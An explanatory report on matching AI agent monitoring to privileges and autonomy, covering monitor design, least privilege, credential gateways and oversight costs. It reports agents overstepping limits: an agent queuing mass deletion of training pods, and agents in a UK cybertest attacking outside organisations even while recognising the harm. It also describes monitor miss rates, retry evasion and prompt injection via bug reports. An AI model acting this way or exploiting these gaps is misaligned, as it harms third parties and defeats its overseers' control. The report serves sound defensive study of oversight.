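# Should the monitoring of an AI agent increase with its privileges and autonomy?

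## What privileges, autonomy and monitoring mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. Software engineering is the largest use so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled tool calls, far more than customer service, sales or finance. Agents make mistakes and sometimes overstep their instructions, so the people who run them monitor what they do. A common proposal is to monitor an agent more closely the more it is allowed to do and the longer it works alone.

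For example, a software team might use four agents to fix a faulty login page. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to the other three, called subagents, and combines their results. The reading subagent goes through bug reports and documentation. The coding subagent edits source files and runs tests. The release subagent can release a new version of the software to customers.

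### Privilege, autonomy and capability

A privilege is something an agent has technical permission to do, such as read a file, send a message or change a database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the sum of these an agent's action space, which includes its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving its steps. Capability is what a model can do if nothing stops it. Each can change while the other two stay the same.

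Suppose the team gives the coding subagent a password to the customer database. Its privileges grow, and a careless command can now damage customer records, but its model and approval points stay the same. Now suppose the release subagent has an approval gate, where it must stop until a person says yes, and the team removes the gate before a weekend. The subagent gains autonomy, but its permissions and skill stay the same. Finally, suppose the team replaces the coding subagent's model with a newer one and leaves every permission and gate alone. The newer model may be able to find a forgotten password in a settings file and work out what it opens, where the old one would have stopped.

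*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes how an agent's autonomy can change while its privileges stay the same. In its example, the model, the tools, the computer and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) are fixed, and only the user's role varies. At the lowest of five levels, the user plans the work and the agent offers search queries. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the research, and the user can comment but cannot take over. At the highest level, the user only observes. The paper also describes an agent that has very few privileges but a great deal of autonomy, because it can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised.

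Usage data also suggest that capability alone doesn't set an agent's autonomy. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone set autonomy, these stretches should have jumped in length when new models came out, but they grew smoothly. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may reflect people changing a default that required approval for every action. Experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners.

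An agent's capability limits the autonomy an organisation can sensibly grant it, according to *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil. A forecasting tool, for example, cannot run a supply chain even if its owners permit it to. Within that limit, the owners choose how much autonomy to grant. In the framework's worked example, the company deliberately gave a data engineering agent less autonomy than it could have handled. Most attempts to measure autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but a benchmark score does not show how often an agent consults its user.

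The papers also differ in what they mean by "agency." *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for what an agent can reach and do, including the information it can see, which comes close to privilege as defined here. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses it for the capacity to act purposefully.

An agent can also bring about actions that its own permissions don't cover. The team's orchestrator may hold no release credentials, but it can tell the release subagent to release. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes this as a general feature of agents that work together, where one agent may lack access to sensitive data but still have the authority to enable another's access.

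### What a monitor receives

A monitor is a person, program or model that examines an agent's actions, outputs, reasoning or internal signals for unwanted behaviour. It mainly examines the trajectory, which is the full record of one agent run, including messages, tool calls and results.

The coding subagent's trajectory for the login fix might start with the orchestrator's instruction, followed by the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), a command to open a file, the file's contents, an edit and a failed test. It might then contain more reasoning, a command that searches the settings files for passwords, the search result and a final message that the fix is ready. A monitor can detect the password search if it receives the tool calls, but not if it receives only the final message. The reasoning may show what the search was for. The trajectory doesn't include the model's internal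 signals. To use those, an operator needs an activation probe, a small classifier that reads them while the model runs.

Giving a monitor more information does not always improve it. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model, acting as a classifier, approves or refuses actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because a plausible excuse could sway the classifier, and removes tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The drawback of removing them is that if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in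 a search or made it up.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found instead that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperformed those with access only to its actions. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested whether a user had authorised a particular step, using only 52 cases, while OpenAI looked for misbehaviour across a broad suite of evaluations.

When several agents are involved, each has its own trajectory, which shows only part of what happened. The release subagent's trajectory begins with an order from the orchestrator, where a user's request would normally be. Anthropic points out that the task looks fully authorised to a monitor that sees only this trajectory, even if no person asked for it.

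### The five parts of monitoring intensity

Monitoring intensity is how much of an agent's activity a team examines, how closely and how soon the team examines it, and what power the team has to stop the agent. It has five parts, which the team can adjust separately.

Coverage is the share of agent activity that any monitor examines. If the team monitors only its release subagent, it covers every release but none of the code changes that went into them. Depth is the kind of evidence the monitor gets, which may be actions only or may also include reasoning and internal signals. Delay is the time between an action and its examination, which can happen before the action, during the run or afterwards.

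A monitor's strength is how well it tells harmful cases from harmless ones. It is measured by the harmful cases the monitor misses and by its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. A human monitor is not necessarily a strong one. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were probably less careful because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, but the gap is very wide.

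The last part is the power to block. Some monitors can refuse an action or halt a run. Others can only write a report.

A good result on one part of monitoring doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which proposes independent testing of developers' monitors, sets out separate claims for whether monitors are present everywhere, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors can be trusted.

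Auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, and the monitor OpenAI was running over its own staff's coding agents in March 2026 show how much "heavily monitored" agents can differ.

| Part | Claude Code auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Riskier actions only; file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier | 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
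| Depth | User messages and tool calls | The whole trajectory, including written reasoning |
| Delay | Before each action runs | After the fact, with human review of more serious cases within 30 minutes |
| Strength | Claude Sonnet 4.6: a quick check, then a slower one if the first raises a flag | GPT-5.4 Thinking, among OpenAI's most powerful models at the time |
| Power to block | Refuses the action; hands over to a person after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | Alerts staff |

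The published results are also hard to compare. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of the real cases of overstepping. OpenAI's monitor has no published miss rate. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate attacks, and none of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported themselves, but this is a fairly weak test, since an act hidden well enough to escape the monitor might escape the employees too.

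Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered successor to its earlier system. The new system starts with activation probes and ends with a human response.

### Preventing, detecting and reversing

What monitoring can achieve depends on how soon it happens and whether it can block actions. Blocking a harmful action before it happens prevents the harm, whereas a later check can only detect it, and someone then has to limit or undo the damage. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes blocking actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight.

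One incident inside Anthropic shows why it matters whether monitoring happens before or after an action. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A reviewer who opened the case half an hour later would only have been able to document the loss.

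Activity logs are worth keeping even where a live monitor is running, because some harmful behaviour is recognisable only long after it happened, as Chan notes in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI. Software practitioners seem to want such records too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners who were asked how they decide what to permit said they considered whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the action was allowed.

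Whether people can undo what an agent did depends on the action. If the release subagent ships a broken login page, the team can restore the old version in minutes. If the broken version showed customers one another's addresses, restoring the old one fixes the page but doesn't undo the disclosure. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction between an agent that commits code to a repository, which people can undo, and one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, which they cannot. Auto mode relies on this difference when it lets edits inside a project pass without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.

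Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample. However, Claude judged each call separately, so the figure cannot account for a series of steps that each look harmless but together have an irreversible effect.

### Four views and five disputes

People hold four competing views on how much to monitor an agent. Some would match oversight to privileges and autonomy, so the release subagent would get closer attention than the reading subagent. They reason from the point in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) that more access and higher stakes mean greater potential harm. Others would restrict authority first, following the rule of least privilege, which gives each agent only the permissions its current task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies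 this rule to agents. A third group would monitor every agent, including the reading subagent, to a common minimum standard. A fourth would relax oversight as an agent proves reliable, so a release subagent with a long clean record would wait for fewer approvals than a new one.

These views differ on five points. The first is what the scale should measure, since the release subagent spends much of its time on harmless steps and the coding subagent occasionally takes a dangerous one. The second is whether monitors belong on the orchestrator, on each subagent or on the messages between them. The third is what can monitor an orchestrator that runs on the strongest model available, which could be a weaker model that its operators trust or another copy of the same model. The fourth is which suspicious cases should be escalated from cheap checks to expensive ones, and how many of those cases people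 can handle. The fifth is cost, above all the cost of monitoring the most capable component.

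## The case for matching oversight to privileges and autonomy

No organisation can examine everything its agents do with equal care, because reviewers' time and computing cost money. Advocates of matching oversight to privileges and autonomy conclude that most of the attention should go to the agents that could do the most damage. In the software team fixing its login page, the release subagent would get the closest monitoring, the coding subagent less, and the reading subagent very little.

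### Why attention should follow access

The expected loss from an agent is the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. Privileges mainly affect severity. A subagent that can only read bug reports can't delete the customer database, even if it misunderstands every report. Autonomy mainly affects probability. An agent that plans its own steps can go wrong in more ways, and if nobody approves those steps, a mistake can grow for longer before anyone notices. Because severity and probability multiply, an agent with wide privileges and a lot of autonomy can carry many times the risk of one with little of either.

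The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts risk factors in much the same way. Its impact factors include access to sensitive data, the power to change data as well as read it, and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. Its likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Access to outside systems appears under both, because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them.

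People also review less carefully when they have more to review. In a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warned that users who see many approval requests begin to approve them without scrutiny. A request about a harmless step therefore takes time and makes the person less likely to catch a harmful one. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take to decide, because very few rejections or very quick decisions may mean that reviewers are no longer checking the actions.

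Reviewing only the dangerous steps could greatly reduce the work of oversight. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its own sample were irreversible actions. At that rate, a person who approved only those actions would see one call in 125, though harm can also build up over reversible steps.

### Laws and guidance that take this view

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

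The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which depends mostly on what a system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants would qualify, but the four agents fixing a login page probably would not, even though one of them can change software that thousands of customers use. The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

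Cybersecurity agencies put more weight on access than the EU does. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write that "privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." They recommend that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve it if the stakes are high. According to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive, they ask for human approval before actions such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records.

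The same agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would have few highly privileged agents to monitor. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was somewhat more permissive in a July notice, advising organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

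IMDA is more concerned with what people can realistically do. It warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and asks for human approval at selected points, such as before an agent makes a payment, permanently deletes data or does something unusual for its role. In the first version of the framework, from January 2026, IMDA applies the same idea to automated monitoring, advising organisations to prioritise high-risk activities such as financial transactions and changes to database records. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it.

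The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus takes a similar position. Because people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, it calls for human decisions at set points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". Between those points, people can watch the agent live, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help them. One of its examples is OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

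The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, proposes detecting agent failures in real time with checks before an action, during the run and across longer sequences in which small failures add up. If a check fails, the agent can stop, hand the decision to a person or try again with a revised plan. This makes the response proportionate as well as the monitoring. IMDA refers readers to this work for examples of where a person should step in.

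The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for the Australian government, does not scale all five parts of monitoring intensity to an agent's privileges. Coverage is the same for every agent, because the agency requires continuous monitoring of each one and of the system as a whole. Human power to block depends on the stakes, and the agency asks for a way for people to intervene in "irreversible or high-risk actions".

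The many similar recommendations are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they are not independent of one another. IMDA staff helped to coordinate the writing of the Singapore Consensus, and the companion report draws on both IMDA's framework and the cybersecurity agencies' guidance. The companion report calls its findings exploratory and leaves out agents that pursue the wrong goals while working as designed. The agreement is good evidence of what regulators and companies consider sensible, but much weaker evidence that proportionate monitoring reduces harm.

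### An illustrative rule for dividing attention

A small calculation illustrates how much more monitoring the view would justify for a riskier agent. The numbers are invented, and none of these organisations uses the calculation.

Suppose the team expects an unmonitored agent to lose it L dollars per day. The team reviews the agent's work m times a day, and each review costs c dollars. Assume that m reviews prevent a share 1 − e^(−km) of the loss, where k describes how effective a review is. With k = 0.5, the first review prevents about 39% of the loss, and each further review prevents about 39% of what remains.

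The team's total daily cost is the loss that still gets through plus the cost of the passes:

L × e^(−km) + c × m

More monitoring is worthwhile as long as it averts more than it costs. At any point, a small increase in m averts loss at a rate of Lk × e^(−km) per pass. The team should stop where this rate has fallen to c, which gives the best number of passes:

m = ln(Lk/c) / k

If Lk is no larger than c, any monitoring costs more than it saves, so the best m is zero. The table applies the rule to the three subagents, with k = 0.5 and c = $20. In a fractional pass, a reviewer covers only part of the day's work.

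| Subagent | Expected daily loss without monitoring | Best number of passes | Daily cost of passes | Loss that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $1,000 | 6.4 | $129 | $40 |
| Coding | $100 | 1.8 | $37 | $40 |
| Reading | $10 | 0 | $0 | $10 |

The release subagent has ten times the stakes of the coding subagent and gets about 3.5 times the monitoring. This ratio shrinks as the stakes grow, because every tenfold increase in L adds the same 4.6 passes. An agent with an expected loss of $10,000 a day would get 11.0 passes, only 1.7 times as many as the release subagent. Monitoring should therefore rise with the stakes, but much more slowly.

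The argument for concentrating attention is strongest when reviewers are scarce. Suppose the team can manage only six passes a day. If it gives two to each subagent, $408 of the combined $1,110 in expected losses remains. If it instead gives 5.3 to the release subagent, 0.7 to the coding subagent and none to the reading subagent, the remaining loss falls by more than half, to $151.

The formula's result of zero passes for the reading subagent depends heavily on the price of a pass. Twenty dollars might buy a short human review, but if an automated monitor could do an equally good pass for 20 cents, the formula would give it 6.4 passes too.

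### Whether a team can know the stakes

To use the rule, a team needs values for L and k, and it will rarely have good ones. Moderate errors matter little because the formula uses a logarithm. An estimate of L that is wrong by a factor of two changes the answer by only 1.4 passes. But estimates of rare disasters can be wrong by far more than a factor of two.

Suppose a bad release would cost the company $1 million, and the release subagent has worked for a year without one. That record is still compatible with a daily risk of up to about 0.8%, by the usual 95% bound. The expected loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about $8,200 a day. The year's record would hardly narrow the best number of passes, which could be anything from zero to more than ten.

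Because L is an average, even a correct value doesn't show how large a single loss could be. An agent that loses $1,000 every day has the same L as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing $1 million. Under the rule, both get the same monitoring, although only the second could bankrupt a small company in a single day.

The direction of the team's error also matters. If the team takes L to be $10 when it is really $1,000, it does no monitoring and loses $1,000 a day, when the best plan would have cost $169 a day in total. If it takes L to be $1,000 when it is really $10, it spends $129 a day to prevent a loss of $10. Underestimating the danger costs about seven times as much here, so a team that is unsure should round its estimates up.

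Teams use privileges as a stand-in for L because they can list an agent's permissions but cannot observe its expected loss. A hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how this can fail. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then uses it to gain the agent's privileges, change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. A team that judged the tool by its own permissions would have monitored it lightly.

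The reading subagent may be in the same position. It reads outsiders' bug reports, and one could contain an instruction that the subagent passes to the orchestrator, which has authority over the release subagent. The reading subagent's expected loss would then include part of the release subagent's, and $10 a day would be far too low.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that IMDA uses as a case study, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. Some of these agents write code and resolve network problems. The company's first public agent mainly answers questions about the company and its products, but it was given more guardrails than the internal agents because outsiders could try to compromise it. The agent with fewer privileges got the stricter controls, which is consistent with matching oversight to expected loss but not with basing it only on the number of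 permissions.

The effectiveness of a pass, k, is just as hard to know, and it may fall as models become more capable. If k is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best number of passes rises from 6.4 to 16.1 for the release subagent but falls to zero for the coding subagent. If k is 0.02, monitoring is not worthwhile even for the release subagent. A weaker monitor should therefore make more passes, unless it is so weak that it is better to stop monitoring and rely on another safeguard, such as removing the permission.

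The formula also assumes that every pass catches the same share of the remaining harm, but six passes by the same model may all miss the same thing. If the monitor cannot recognise half of the possible harm, the best number of passes for the release subagent falls only slightly, to 5.1, but the loss that gets through rises from $40 to $540 a day. The team's monitoring budget would be almost the same in both cases. To find out which case applies, the team would have to stage its own attacks and count how many the monitor catches, and this would still test only the kinds of attack that someone had thought of.

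These problems make the rule less reliable for setting exact amounts of monitoring, but they matter less when the rule is used to compare agents. The team can be fairly confident that an agent with release credentials needs more monitoring than one without them, provided that the second agent cannot influence the first.

### How companies put it into practice

Dayos, a business automation company in IMDA's collection of case studies, replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent. It first assessed each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer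 must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

Dayos restricts the agent's authority in its top tier, keeping it away from the highest-stakes work instead of monitoring it most closely there. The company says it will reconsider this as safeguards improve.

The bottom tier also has a weakness. Dayos classes access requests as low-risk and reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but cannot undo what someone read or copied before the next audit. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a system, but not how much harm the tiers prevent.

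The Chinese technology company Tencent applies a similar scale to single actions in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. As IMDA describes the default settings, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a type of shell command can be permanent within a project. If a later command fits an approved pattern but looks suspicious, for example because it also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again. This check addresses a weakness of fixed tiers, where an attacker can hide a dangerous step inside a routine one.

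The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get a formal impact assessment, and those above are also checked for how they fit into the company's systems. MSD has decided that monitoring is not enough at the highest levels, so it is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. It wants this software in place before it allows the agents more autonomy.

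OpenAI varies its safeguards with a model's capability and how close it is to release. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The cybersecurity agencies instead start from the permissions an organisation grants. A model in a laboratory may have few official permissions and still be dangerous if it is capable enough to get around them.

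OpenAI's internal rules also require monitoring for workloads that use tools and run on models above a certain size. Tool use and model size are rough measures of privilege and capability, respectively.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026. It expanded the monitoring of its models' written reasoning, using activation probes and multi-stage automated investigators. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek points out that keeping increasingly autonomous models contained may now require slower training cycles. More oversight therefore means delay as well as more reviewers and computing, and a fuller version of the allocation rule would have to count that delay in c.

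An episode at OpenAI supports the link between autonomy and oversight. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI explains that the same persistence gives such a model "more opportunities to take unwanted actions", including some that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss. It therefore began with limited internal use under monitoring. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not caught, so they paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. They then restored access and kept monitoring the model. OpenAI credits both the limits and the monitoring, so the episode supports restricting a new agent's use as much as watching it closely.

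## The case for restricting authority before monitoring it

OpenAI limited its long-running model to internal use until it understood the model better. People who would restrict authority first want such limits to be the normal starting point for every agent. If an agent has a dangerous permission that it seldom needs, they would remove the permission rather than monitor its use. A monitor can miss a harmful action or notice it too late, which is not a risk when the action is technically impossible.

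Restricting an agent's authority has a larger advantage over monitoring when the agent can try repeatedly. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of real oversteps and hands over to a person after three refusals in a row. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that kept trying would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one of its first three attempts through. They probably aren't independent, so this is a rough guide. An agent without the necessary permission will fail however often it tries, provided the barrier works.

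### Least privilege, from programs to agents

The rule of least privilege is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They compared this to the military rule of "need to know". They argued mainly that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, but also that it helps monitoring, because investigators have fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

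The same paper sets out a rule called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. Without it, a program could pass one check at the start and then act without further checks. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computer systems could rely on recording break-ins instead of preventing them, because a clever attacker might erase the record.

Least privilege suits conventional programs because their developers know in advance what the programs will do. A payroll program reads working hours and writes payslips, and it will need the same files next month. An agent receives a goal in ordinary language, chooses its own tools and revises its plan after each result. The coding subagent might start with the layout of the login page, then discover that the fault lies in how the page reads customer accounts. Its original permissions would then be too narrow, but if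 the team adds access to the accounts, the permissions will be too broad as soon as the subagent has found the fault.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, concludes that fixing a flexible agent's permissions in advance conflicts with least privilege. The user's request can also be unclear. In conventional software, a user makes an exact request by clicking a button. But a user may forward an agent a long email thread with a one-line instruction, and the agent then has to work out how much authority the user meant to give it.

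One way to restrict an agent's authority is to decide on permission at each tool call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat this as an application of complete mediation. In their view, the system should confirm both that the credential is valid and that a person delegated this particular action, on this particular target, for the current task.

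This extra check is meant to stop what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The release subagent would be a confused deputy if it used its valid credential to ship new software because an outsider had planted an instruction in a bug report.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the coding subagent finds that the login page fails only for certain customers and requests access to their account records. It has no database access yet. The easiest solution would be to give it the database password, but that would also let it read, change or delete everything else in the database.

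Under least privilege, the subagent asks for narrower access. An authorisation server that the subagent doesn't control issues a credential for this task that lets the subagent read the account-status column in a test copy of the database. The credential identifies both the subagent and the engineer who asked for the fix. South explains that many current systems log an agent's action as if the user had taken it, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

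The model doesn't need to see the credential. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026), an opinion piece by a designer of such systems, recommends that a trusted gateway hold the credential and attach it to each call that passes the check. The model then can't copy the credential into a file or reveal it to an outsider.

When the subagent writes a database query, the gateway intercepts it and sends the details to a separate policy service. The service checks the action, target and task against the team's rules and returns "permit" or "deny". If the subagent tries to delete records, the service denies the request, however persuasive the subagent's reasoning, because that reasoning is not part of the service's input. The rules are ordinary code, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same result.

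Isolation restricts actions that would not pass through the gateway. The coding subagent runs in a container, a closed-off environment that holds only the project's files. Its network connection reaches only the gateway and a site for downloading software libraries. If the subagent finds a forgotten password for the real customer database in a settings file, it still cannot connect to that database. Isolation is especially important for agents that operate a browser or a desktop because, as South warns, these agents bypass the controls that companies build into their programming interfaces.

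The credential expires after 30 minutes or when the subagent finishes, whichever comes first. If the work takes longer, the subagent has to request access again, and the server can check whether it still needs it. Automatic renewal would turn this temporary permission into a permanent one, though it would be more convenient.

The team may also have to revoke the credential during the run. If the engineer discovers planted instructions in one of the bug reports, she can revoke the credential so that the next query fails. This works only if the gateway checks the credential's status at every call. Some services accept a credential until it expires without checking with the issuer, so revocation could take up to 30 minutes to work. Revocation also cannot retrieve anything the subagent has already read.

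Delegation between agents needs a further rule. Bhushan argues that authority should narrow at each step from one agent to the next, and that a subagent should never receive more than the agent that called it. The software team breaks this rule because its orchestrator has no release credentials but can order a release. To comply, the team could issue a release credential only for a version that a named engineer had approved, so that an order from the orchestrator would not be enough.

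### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a barrier

It would be much easier to write "do not touch the customer database" in the coding subagent's instructions. This would make the model less likely to open the database, but the model could still open it.

The model also receives the instruction as text, together with bug reports, web pages and its own notes. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data, so a sentence an attacker plants in a bug report can compete with the team's instruction. Even without an attacker, the same prompt can lead to different behaviour in different runs.

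A prompt can also describe a barrier that doesn't exist, so checking only the prompt can mislead a reviewer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Bhushan, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

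Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. The guidance covers only cybersecurity tests, but its reasoning also applies to agents in everyday use. Prompts are still worth writing because they take almost no effort and can cover situations that no fixed rule anticipates.

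### A test in which access exceeded authority

A July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK's AISI is the clearest example so far of agents misusing access that their operators had given them for another purpose. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. It had given the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs used the connection to act against people and organisations outside the test.

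The table combines AISI's counts with a figure from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In several cases, however, harm was narrowly avoided, and only because someone outside the institute was alert.

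None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something its operators never intended. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the security controls, as OpenAI's models did in a separate incident that reached the AI company Hugging Face. Stronger containment would not have helped AISI, because the agents used access that AISI had left open.

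The same access had seemed reasonable with earlier models, and AISI says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A permission can therefore become excessive without anyone changing it, because a more capable model can do more with it.

The test also shows that monitoring can detect a problem days after it starts. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But they were relying on general security monitoring, and AISI thinks that a system built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The incident is therefore good evidence against combining open access with weak monitoring, but it cannot show whether narrower access would have worked better than strong monitoring.

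Narrowing the permission to a list of approved sites might not have been enough, because many sites that offer software for download also let visitors post messages or submit code. AISI would have had to allow downloads from those sites while blocking posts to them.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but such an instruction is unlikely to be a reliable safeguard if a model can identify the harm and still go ahead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other models from several providers behaved similarly.

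Mythos 5's rate of about one in five should not be applied to ordinary use, because the task was very hard, the usual filters were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. Internet access used to be the default for tests, but staff now have to justify it. Later in October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

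### What current permission systems lack

The permission systems available to users fall well short of the design in the login example. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026, most of them research proposals, that let users set permissions for their own agents. Twelve of the systems tried to reduce the user's work, eleven expressed permissions in a precise formal language, and twelve enforced them with fixed rules or the user's own decisions instead of another AI model's judgement. No system fully achieved all three aims.

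These aims can conflict. Five of the systems save the user work by predicting the right permissions from the request or its context. But a wrong prediction can give the agent access that the user never meant to grant, and a strict gateway will not prevent this because it enforces the permissions it is given.

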